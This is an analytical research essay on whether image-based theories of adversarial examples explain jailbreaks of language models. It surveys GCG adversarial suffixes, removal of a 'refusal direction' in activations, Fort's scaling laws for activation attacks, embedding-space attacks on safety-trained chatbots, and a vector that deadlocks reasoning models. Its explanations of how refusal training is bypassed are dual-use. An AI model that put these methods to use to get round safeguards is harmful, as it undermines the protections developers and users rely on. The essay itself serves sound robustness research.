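# Whether theories of adversarial examples built for images explain attacks on language models

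## What the image theories claim, and how language models differ

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give an output its makers did not want. Most research on adversarial examples has studied image classifiers, which assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved a photograph's pixel values up or down by 0.007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time. That is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet put the altered picture in a different category.

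Attacks on language models, the systems behind chatbots, look different. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that adds text, called an adversarial suffix, after an unchanged request that a chatbot would normally refuse. A search program with access to the model's internals chooses the suffix piece by piece, keeping replacements that make the model more likely to open its reply with agreement. This method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), became the standard one. The suffix is mostly gibberish to a human reader. The attack got Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, to produce 99 of the 100 harmful behaviours in a test set. Any prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it learned to refuse is called a jailbreak.

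Image models and language models can both do well on ordinary inputs yet fail on inputs found by a search, and researchers have not settled whether the two failures share a cause. The theories built for images fall into three families, which attribute the failures to the geometry of high-dimensional inputs, to predictive patterns that people do not use, or to the amount of data that robust learning needs. Language models differ in that they read discrete text, generate replies one token at a time, and learn to refuse late in training. Each of these differences makes some assumption of the image theories harder to apply.

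### Geometry and dimension

A linear model scores an input of n numbers by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The most damaging choice adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, and the score then moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the average size of a weight. The change to any single number never exceeds ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n.

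*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks image attacks on colour pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, each of which has 150,528 values. If ε is 0.007 and, for illustration, the weights have an average size of 0.01, the score can move by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, that shift can lower the model's probability for a cat from 99.9 percent to under 3 percent. Random noise of the same size per pixel typically shifts the score by only about 0.03 when the weights are equal in size, because its contributions mostly cancel.

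Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for a linear account of adversarial examples to apply, because designers favour components that behave linearly and so are easier to train. Their evidence was an attack that takes one step, of size ε per pixel, in the direction given by the linear formula, and that worked on a wide variety of networks. For a language model, the account implies that an attacker who can adjust twice as many internal numbers, each by the same small amount, should get about twice the effect.

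Two related arguments concern distance. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, assume that natural data fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs. A classifier can draw its boundary correctly on the sheet and wrongly just off it, and in high dimensions many directions lead off the sheet. The second argument, based on concentration, does not assume such a sheet. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved that on a high-dimensional sphere even a small set of errors lies near almost every point. If a classifier is right on a share p of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 1 percent errors, that is about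 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000, for any model. A network they trained to tell two such spheres apart made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

Real pictures do not spread evenly over a sphere. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real data and concluded that it cannot be the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, reaches much the same conclusion. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that concentration explains why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why simple algorithms find them so easily. This distinction matters for text, where finding the attack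 has often been the hard part.

### Features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise from the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, because a small change to the input can reverse what it predicts. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns both robust and non-robust features.

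Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked a target class, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier answer with that class, and labelled the altered picture as that class. A picture that still plainly showed a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on only these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3 percent right when they had chosen the targets at random, and 43.7 percent when they had given each class a fixed wrong target. Guessing gives 10 percent, and normal training gives 95.3 percent.

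The lower figure is more informative because, under the fixed scheme, everything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong label. Anything the classifier learned about real dogs and cats must have come from the perturbations. An adversarial perturbation therefore contains real information about its target class.

This leads to a prediction about transfer, which is when an attack succeeds on a model it wasn't optimized against. Two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one model should reverse them in the other.

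Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each on mislabelled pictures made by attacking a standard ResNet-50 classifier, with one fixed wrong target for each class. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures.

The theory does not cover every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the mislabelling result and calls attacks that use no feature of the data "adversarial bugs", a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. For language models, the theory predicts that a successful suffix contains a pattern that really does accompany compliant replies in ordinary text, and that the suffix also works on other models that learned from similar text.

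### The data that robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared how many labelled examples a learner needs with and without an attacker. In their model, the points of two classes in d dimensions are normally distributed around the centres θ and −θ. The coordinates of θ have size about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has size about d^(1/4), which is larger than the signal in high dimensions. One labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1 percent error when there is no attacker. To keep the error that low when an attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε, the learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples (for ε above a small threshold).

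The linear formula shows where the square root comes from. A classifier that uses the average of n examples as its weights has weights of typical size d^(1/4)/√n, mostly noise that averaging hasn't removed. The signal adds about d to the score, and an attacker can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights, roughly ε · d · d^(1/4)/√n. The signal exceeds this loss only if √n is greater than ε · d^(1/4), so n must be greater than ε²√d, up to a constant. With a hundred times as many dimensions, the classifier needs ten times as many examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every learning algorithm that differs only by a factor of log d, so no other method can do much better.

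Their experiments are consistent with the theory. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly classified almost all of its training images, even when they were attacked, but only 47 percent of attacked images it had not seen. If the same holds for language models, teaching them to resist attacks should take far more examples than teaching ordinary refusal, and the number should grow with the amount of text the attacker may add, though less than proportionally.

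### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the remaining steps. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from the current and earlier positions, weighted by their computed relevance, and a small network then adds a term computed from the current position alone. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a score for each vocabulary item and converts the scores into probabilities.

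The software draws one token from these probabilities, or takes the likeliest, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

p(reply | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next one. Chatbot software also wraps the user's message in fixed marker tokens that the user normally cannot change. The last of these tokens open the assistant's turn, and they are where the model does its final computation before it replies.

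Language models learn to refuse late in training. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers first train a model to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model follows instructions poorly and reproduces the abuse and bias in that text. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions with suitable answers, and on human judgements of which replies are better. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning in which the preferred answer to a harmful request is to decline. It adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned.

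Arditi and colleagues looked for the trace that this training leaves. They ran chat models on harmful and on harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the marker tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

This vector, r, is the refusal direction. The researchers computed candidates for r at many layers and token positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. In 13 open models, removing the component along r from the activations made the models answer most harmful requests, while adding r made them refuse harmless ones. With r added, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

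Later work complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of questions too incomplete to answer. Typical pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

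Recognizing harm also seems to be separate from refusing. A model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal, as Zhao and colleagues found in 2025, according to the review of earlier work in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured a cosine of 0.16 between the directions for harm and refusal in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. An attack may therefore leave the model's assessment of a request unchanged and affect only how that assessment leads to a reply.

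### Four differences that matter

Every formula above contains an ε, which has no natural counterpart in text because a token can't change by an invisibly small amount the way a pixel can. Researchers who attack text classifiers have therefore had to define a small change themselves. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, call a change small if d(x, x′) < γ, where the user chooses the distance d. For text, they required the altered sentence to stay close in meaning to the original and about as probable. Replacing roughly a tenth of the words with near-synonyms cut one classifier's accuracy on restaurant and business reviews from 94.7 to 33.2 percent. They traced such failures to a problem specific to discrete data, which is that many tokens correlate with a label by chance when the vocabulary is large and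 the training set is limited. Unlike the features of Ilyas and colleagues, these correlations don't hold up on new data.

For jailbreaks, there is no reason to limit how far a prompt can change, even if researchers have chosen a way to measure that distance. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that image changes are limited because turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful reply is a failure whatever the prompt was, so researchers let the attacker write anything. The discreteness of text also offers little protection against attackers who swap whole tokens. Schmidt and colleagues showed that when every coordinate is +1 or −1, rounding the input removes small perturbations, and robustness no longer requires extra training data. But swapping a token flips coordinates from −1 to +1, which rounding does not undo.

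An attacker can also choose the dimension of the input to a language model, by lengthening the prompt up to the limit of the model's context. The image theorems assume a fixed dimension, since a 224 × 224 picture always has 150,528 values. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, but these are isolated points in the space of embeddings. Even if some nearby vector would defeat the model, there may be no string of tokens that produces it.

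A language model also outputs a sequence rather than a single label. A classifier's label is right or wrong, but a reply may start by agreeing and end by refusing, or comply without providing anything useful. The reply therefore has to be judged, and Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that the judge is often another language model. The same prompt can also produce different replies because the software samples tokens at random. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) concludes that assessing robustness therefore means comparing distributions of replies. Any boundary between refusing and complying depends on the choice of judge and probability threshold.

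Language models also learn that boundary differently. An image classifier learns its categories throughout training, from the same data that supply its features. A language model first learns from a huge body of text in which nobody marked requests as acceptable or not, then learns to refuse from a much smaller set. A feature theory therefore has to specify which stage supplied the feature that an attack exploits, and a sample-size theory has to specify which examples count.

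### Explaining an attack and fitting it

The image theories have so many adjustable parts that some version of each can fit almost any successful attack. To explain an attack, a theory should have a premise that holds in the attacked model, as shown by some measurement other than the attack's success, and it should make a prediction that an experiment could have contradicted.

The linear account shows why a theory's premise needs its own test. It led to a one-step attack that works, but not for the reason the account gives. If the account were right, an image network would be linear along the path between a picture and its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the network's output bent many times along that path, more than along a path in a random direction.

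The concentration theory has a similar problem. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on the same pictures, prepared at four resolutions. Attacks became easier as resolution rose, as the theory predicts. For one classifier of seed photographs, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 percent of pictures was ten times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. But the theorems assume that each class spreads smoothly through the space of images, and the measured classes occupied a share of that space that shrank exponentially with dimension. With those measurements, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example fell below zero, so it placed no constraint on that probability. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) had already proved that a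 robust classifier can exist only for data packed into such small volumes.

The feature account has stronger support, because Ilyas and colleagues tested the supposed cause by changing it. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a robust model, and ordinary training on it produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack. A comparable test for language models would be to remove the pattern that a suffix is thought to exploit and check whether the suffix stops working.

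The same caution applies to the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues selected this direction because it controls refusal, so we should expect a suffix that makes a model comply to lower the activation along it. Observing that drop shows where in the network the suffix has its effect, but doesn't explain why this suffix causes the drop when most other strings of the same length do not.

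## How many output tokens an attacker can fix by changing activations

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) is the most direct test of the dimension account on language models. Fort compares how much of the input an attacker controls with how many outputs the model can choose between. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reads 150,528 pixel values and picks one of 1,000 categories, which takes only about 10 bits to specify. Fort argues that a region where the classifier gives any chosen wrong answer probably lies close to the original picture, because there are so many directions in which to move the picture and so few categories. Attacks should then become harder as the number of possible outputs grows, and fail once it exceeds what the attacker controls.

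Image classifiers have too few categories to test that prediction. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000^t possible continuations of t tokens, and the experimenter can choose t.

Fort gave each model a context of random tokens, let the attacker add any vector to the embedding of each of the first a tokens, and picked a random string of t tokens as the target. Fort then used gradients to search for vectors that would make the model continue the context with exactly that string when it picked its most likely token at every step. Fort calls the altered vectors activations, but in all the detailed experiments they are embeddings, which no layer has yet processed. Exploratory runs at later layers worked equally well.

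### Counting bits in and bits out

If an embedding has d numbers stored in p bits each, an attacker who controls a embeddings controls a·d·p bits, or f·a·d·p bits if only a fraction f of the numbers in each embedding may change. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V items takes log₂V bits, so picking a string of t tokens takes t·log₂V bits. Fort also tried to make a single change work on n different contexts at once, each with its own target, which multiplies the number of output bits by n.

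Now assume that the attacker needs χ bits of input to fix each bit of output. The longest string the attacker can force, t_max, satisfies

f · a · d · p = χ · n · t_max · log₂V,

and solving for t_max gives Fort's scaling law:

t_max = κ · f · a / n, where κ = d · p / (χ · log₂V).

Fort defines the attack multiplier, κ, as the number of output tokens an attacker can fix by fully controlling one embedding. The attack resistance, χ, would equal 1 if every input bit could fix one output bit.

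Pythia-70M, the smallest of a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has d = 512, p = 16 and V = 50,304. One embedding has 8,192 bits, and one output token takes 15.6 bits. If χ were 1, a single embedding could fix about 525 tokens. Fort measured 24.2 tokens, so χ is about 21.7.

### What Fort measured

For each setting, Fort fitted a curve of success rate against target length and defined t_max as the length at which success fell to 50 percent. The eight models came from three families.

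| Model | Parameters | d | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
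| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

The best evidence for the law comes from experiments on a single model, Pythia-1.4B. Fort varied a and n from 1 to 8 and f from one-eighth to 1, and the results fell along a single line when plotted against f·a/n. Letting the attacker change only half of an embedding reduced the number of output tokens they could fix about as much as requiring the same change to work on two contexts. Since the model stayed the same, this is good evidence that the amount of input the attacker controls determines how much output they can fix.

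The comparison between models is weaker. All eight use 16-bit numbers and vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so the table tests only whether κ grows in proportion to d. If it did, χ would be the same in every row. Only the Pythia family fits the range of about 16 to 25 that Fort's abstract gives for χ, which it calls remarkably constant. Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B all have embeddings of 2,048 numbers, yet changing one embedding fixes 43 tokens in Phi-1 and 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-2.8B has a larger embedding than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller κ.

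The meaning of the 50 percent is also unclear. Fort's text defines success as producing the whole target string, but the plotted curves show the fraction of target tokens that the model predicted correctly. If t_max comes from those curves, the attacker gets about half the tokens right at that length, which is much weaker than producing the whole string.

The distance between the altered embedding and the target tokens had surprisingly little effect. In Pythia-70M, the only model Fort tested this way, inserting up to 100 random tokens between them caused no visible loss of control. Beyond that, κ fell in proportion to the logarithm of the distance, but one embedding still fixed about 8 tokens at a distance of 2,000.

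### Replacing tokens instead of vectors

Ordinary users of a chatbot can't alter embeddings, so Fort also measured what an attacker can do by choosing tokens. A chosen token supplies log₂V bits instead of d·p. If χ stays the same, the multiplier should shrink in that proportion:

κ_token = κ · log₂V / (d · p) = 24.2 × 15.6 / 8,192 ≈ 0.046.

One replaced token should therefore fix about a twentieth of an output token. The embedding size cancels out of the formula, which simplifies to κ_token = 1/χ.

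To check this on Pythia-70M, Fort took contexts of 40 random tokens and replaced tokens from the start, one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the best. Reaching a 50 percent success rate took 11.7 replaced tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. The ratios of target length to attack length are 0.085, 0.120 and 0.120.

These figures are 1.8 to 2.6 times the prediction. Fort says in the introduction that the two kinds of attack are within a factor of 2 of each other, which is true only for one-token targets. The averaged result, 0.12, is off by a factor of 2.6, a figure Fort gives later in the paper. That is still a respectable match for such a simple formula, applied to two attacks whose multipliers differ by a factor of two hundred.

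The true gap could be larger, because the search fixed each token before moving to the next and so covered only a tiny share of the possible combinations. This makes 0.12 a lower bound. The upper bound is about 1, because *a* tokens can form only *V^a* different prompts, and a model that always takes its most likely token gives each prompt one continuation. The real multiplier for tokens is therefore between 2.6 and 22 times the predicted value.

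The match also depends on how bits of control are counted. Fort suspects that trained models don't use all 16 bits of each number. If they used about 6, the prediction would agree with the measurement exactly, but the experiment doesn't measure how many they use. The straight-line relation with f·a/n doesn't depend on how bits are counted, so it is better evidence than the agreement between tokens and embeddings.

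### Measurements on larger models

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, closely related experiment on text compression. The researchers kept a model's weights fixed and trained one new input vector, placed before the text, until the model reproduced a chosen passage. The theoretical limit they derive is Fort's formula with χ = 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens from a novel or 792 tokens of random dictionary words.

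Four of the models Kuratov and colleagues tested are also in Fort's table. For random words they report 72 tokens in Pythia-410M and 139 in Pythia-1.4B, close to Fort's 70 and 128. The results differ more for Pythia-160M (65 against Fort's 36) and Pythia-2.8B (141 against 105). The two methods aren't strictly comparable, because Kuratov and colleagues required 99 percent of the tokens to be right, and dictionary words are easier to predict than random tokens. But both studies found that Pythia-2.8B gains little or nothing from its larger embedding. Kuratov and colleagues also found that capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of trained vectors, as Fort's law predicts for a. Thirty-two vectors were enough for 2,016 tokens in Pythia-160M.

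Kuratov and colleagues added a new vector instead of perturbing an existing input, and got strings of similar length to Fort's. This suggests that Fort's κ measures how much information an input vector can carry into the model. The image theories are meant to explain the effect of small changes, but Fort put no limit on the size of the vectors added to the activations and left size-limited attacks to future work. Fort's experiments therefore have no equivalent of the ε in the linear account.

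Later results also suggest that dimension alone doesn't determine capacity. Pythia-1.4B, OLMo-1B and Mamba-1.4B all take input vectors of 2,048 numbers and have vocabularies of nearly the same size, but Kuratov and colleagues fitted 139, 249 and 288 random-word tokens, respectively, into one vector. They suggest that the quality of a model's training affects how much of the vector it can use.

*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) varied depth directly by keeping only the first few layers of Qwen3-8B and training the shortened model briefly to compensate for the removed layers. It then measured how many tokens of a novel one vector could reproduce exactly. One vector could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The input vector had the same dimension throughout.

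The measured capacity also depends on the search method. Tarasov and colleagues raised it from 335 tokens to 957 for another model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by changing only how the search represented the vector, without restricting which vectors it could reach. Any measured κ is therefore a lower bound, and some of the differences in Fort's table may reflect how well one search procedure suited each model.

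Tarasov and colleagues also show why 99 percent token accuracy can mislead, since it doesn't establish that an attacker can force a long string. Researchers usually compute this accuracy by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. The remaining errors tended to fall on the first two tokens, and a model generating text from its own output never recovers from a wrong start. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 99.1 percent to 0.4 percent when the model had to continue from its own output. When Tarasov and colleagues extended the target one token at a time and required a perfect match, a single vector still fixed 1,438 tokens on average in that model.

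### Which outputs a prompt can reach

In control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, the reachable set is the set of outputs that some input can produce. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to prompts in *What's the Magic Word?*. For Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, they searched for a prefix of up to 10 tokens that would make their chosen token the model's most likely next one.

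When the target was the token that actually came next in the article, the search succeeded over 97 percent of the time. It succeeded at least 85 percent of the time for the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was 46 percent. Pythia-70M, which is a hundred times smaller, needed 11.7 tokens to reach 50 percent on a similar task in Fort's experiment. The searches and contexts differed, but Fort's formula predicts a rough match if χ is similar, because κ_token doesn't depend on embedding size.

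Among the target tokens that Bhargava and colleagues managed to produce, unlikely ones needed prompts about as long as likely ones did. Prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. A short prompt may therefore be able to produce a harmful reply even when that reply initially has a very low probability.

They also proved a limit for a single attention layer. Suppose the layer reads some fixed text along with k vectors that the attacker controls. At each position, let u be the part of the output from the fixed text alone that does not point towards the desired output. The attacker cannot reach that output if, at any position,

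‖u‖ > k · γ.

The quantity γ depends on the fixed text, on how far the layer's weights can stretch a vector, and on the largest size allowed for the attacker's vectors. Each controlled vector can cancel only a limited amount of u, so an attacker who controls more vectors can produce more outputs. Without a limit on vector size, γ is unbounded, so the theorem does not constrain attacks like Fort's.

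By contrast, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that, for almost every setting of its weights, a standard stack of transformer layers can produce any sequence of output vectors from some sequence of input vectors. Each layer normalizes its input before computing what to add to it, so the added term is bounded, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that a suitable input exists. But this result lets the attacker choose one input vector for every output vector, so it can't explain how one vector fixes a hundred tokens. The guarantee fails for even two steps of generation if the first output vector becomes the next input, because the second output can then differ from the first by only a bounded amount. The result also doesn't cover prompts made of tokens.

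An output is also much easier to reach with a search than by asking for it. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three instruction-trained models for stories at a given level of formality and told them after each attempt how far off they were. They counted a level as controllable if at least 90 percent of opening conversations could lead to it. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. In a separate comparison of Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones covered more of the range. The paper's guarantees apply only to the kinds of request sampled, so they don't limit what an attacker could achieve by searching for unusual prompts.

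### How much control a jailbreak needs

Fort's targets were random strings, the hardest kind to force, and the models had no refusal training. A jailbreak requires much less control over the output, because the choice between complying and refusing is a single bit and many different replies count as compliance.

Suppose a model would begin its reply by agreeing only once in a million tries. Making it agree almost every time takes control of about 20 bits of output, because 2²⁰ is about a million. By Fort's measurements, one embedding in Pythia-1.4B can fix 128 tokens of 15.6 bits each, or about 2,000 bits. An attacker who controls one embedding would have about a hundred times the capacity needed, which is consistent with how easily embedding-space attacks succeed against safety-trained models.

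The margin is smaller for tokens. At 0.12 output tokens per replaced token, a suffix of 20 tokens can fix about 37 bits in Pythia-70M, roughly twice what this example requires. Refusal training may change these numbers, and 0.12 is a lower bound. A suffix of that length seems to have enough capacity, yet almost all strings of 20 tokens fail as jailbreaks. We can infer from capacity that a successful suffix may exist, but not which strings work, how hard they are to find, or why one model resists better than another of the same size.

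Attacks that use no optimization are further evidence that jailbreaks need little control. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes adding random vectors to the activations at one layer before each token of the reply. Across open models with different degrees of safety training, some of these changes succeeded as attacks, and the success rate rose as the reply grew longer. If one random change in a thousand works, the attacker needs only about 10 bits of selection to find one.

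A more telling experiment would measure κ in the same model before and after training it to resist jailbreaks. If the model became harder to jailbreak while κ stayed the same, capacity could not have been limiting the attacks. Fort assumes that χ is the same for all models but thinks adversarial training (training a model on attacks against it) would probably change χ.

Forcing an exact string also differs from getting past a refusal because the attacker must already have the text. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that such an attack can't extract dangerous information that the attacker lacks. The jailbreaks that do extract it force only a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is", and leave the model to supply the rest. The model must still work normally for this to succeed, and vectors optimized to force text interfere with that. When Tarasov and colleagues put such a vector in front of the questions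 in HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 62 to 41 percent, even though the original text was still in the prompt. Guessing gives 25 percent. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little harm.

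## Attacks that work on embeddings but are hard to carry back to text

By Fort's count of bits, an attacker who can rewrite one embedding has far more control than a jailbreak needs. The margin is much smaller for an attacker who can only choose tokens. Experiments on safety-trained models show a similar difference. Attacks on embeddings took about ten steps in the first published tests, in 2023, while the standard text attack needs many thousands of times as many runs of the model. This gap tests the image theories, which concern inputs that can change by small amounts. It also makes robustness harder to measure, since a text attack can fail because the model is robust or because the search is too weak.

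### A few gradient steps are enough

In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. They repeatedly applied Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step image attack to the embeddings to make the model more likely to begin its reply with an opening that agreed to the request. They set no limit on how far the embeddings could move in total. The model produced the agreeing opening for every request in the test set, after an average of 8.8 passes through the network.

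In a larger follow-up, *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) left the request unchanged and added up to 20 optimized vectors after it. They tested four open models of about 7 billion parameters. When they optimized the vectors separately for each request, the attack succeeded on every request for Llama 2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, a Meta model for classifying unsafe text. The lowest success rate on Vicuna was 99.4 percent.

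Their criterion was generous, since it counted a request as a success if any reply produced during the optimization contained no phrase from a list of refusals. When they counted only the reply at the first step where the target opening appeared, one of the success rates on Llama 2 dropped from 100 to 68.5 percent, so the model did not always comply after an agreeing opening.

A single set of vectors optimized on 130 requests also succeeded on 93.6 percent of the remaining ones. Retraining the model's weights to remove its refusals, the usual alternative for someone who has the model's files, had a success rate of 88.8 percent and took more computation.

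Embedding attacks on single requests needed nine iterations on average. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) reports that token searches such as GCG typically run the model more than 100,000 times for one prompt. The speed of the embedding attacks fits the linear account, which predicts that following the gradient should work quickly on a continuous input.

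It is less clear how useful the resulting replies were. Schwinn and colleagues found that replies given under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary ones, meaning a language model could predict them more easily. Lower perplexity can indicate fluency or repetition, and their 2023 paper describes attacked models that got stuck repeating a phrase. The researchers did not check whether the replies were correct.

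They came closer to measuring content by attacking a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The original model answered 34.5 percent of a set of questions about the books, and the retrained one answered 3.6 percent. Under embedding attack, the retrained model gave the right answer at least once for 30.9 percent of the questions. The target openings did not contain the answers, so the attack brought out information that the attacker had not supplied. But drawing 100 random replies to each question without an attack produced the right answer at least once for 27.8 percent, so much of the recovery probably came from making many attempts.

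### Why rounding to the nearest token fails

An attacker could use an embedding attack on a chatbot that accepts only text by replacing each optimized vector with the token whose embedding is closest. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*. On 200 harmful requests, the rounded suffixes succeeded 5 percent of the time on Llama 2 and between 13 and 24.5 percent of the time on four other models. The researchers used stricter judges than the list of refusal phrases, which accounts for part of the drop.

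*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), examines why an attack on embeddings can fail when it is converted to text. The attack was meant to keep reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, reasoning forever, rather than to jailbreak them. The researchers trained a single vector and put it in front of mathematics problems. With the vector, an 8-billion-parameter model reached the 4,000-token limit on all 50 school-level problems, compared with 2 percent without it. When the researchers rounded the vector to the nearest token, the attack's loss (the quantity that training had reduced) typically returned to its starting value.

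Rounding can only work if the distance from the vector v to the nearest token embedding e is smaller than the attack's tolerance, which is the distance that v can move in that direction before the attack stops working:

‖v − e‖ < tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this condition fails in three ways. They trained two vectors independently and tried mixtures of them. Mixtures close to either vector still worked, which shows that each vector could be changed slightly and still work. After rounding, every mixture and both original vectors failed.

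They then tried to widen the tolerance by adding random noise to the vector throughout training. The entries of the model's own token embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Training still converged with noise of 0.2, ten times as large, yet the rounded vectors failed as before.

An attack can survive heavy random noise yet fail when v is rounded to a real token. Random noise points in no particular direction, so most of its effect cancels, as it does when someone adds noise to a photograph. Rounding, however, removes whatever distinguishes v from every token in the vocabulary, which likely includes what the optimization added. A vector trained under heavy noise may also become much longer than any token's embedding, which would make the shift even larger.

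For the third test, Zhang and colleagues rounded the vector at intervals during training and continued from the rounded version. The loss jumped at every rounding, and the jumps did not shrink as training went on. Other ways of measuring distance did no better. They eventually wrote the vector into the model's table of embeddings, which only someone who controls the model's files can do.

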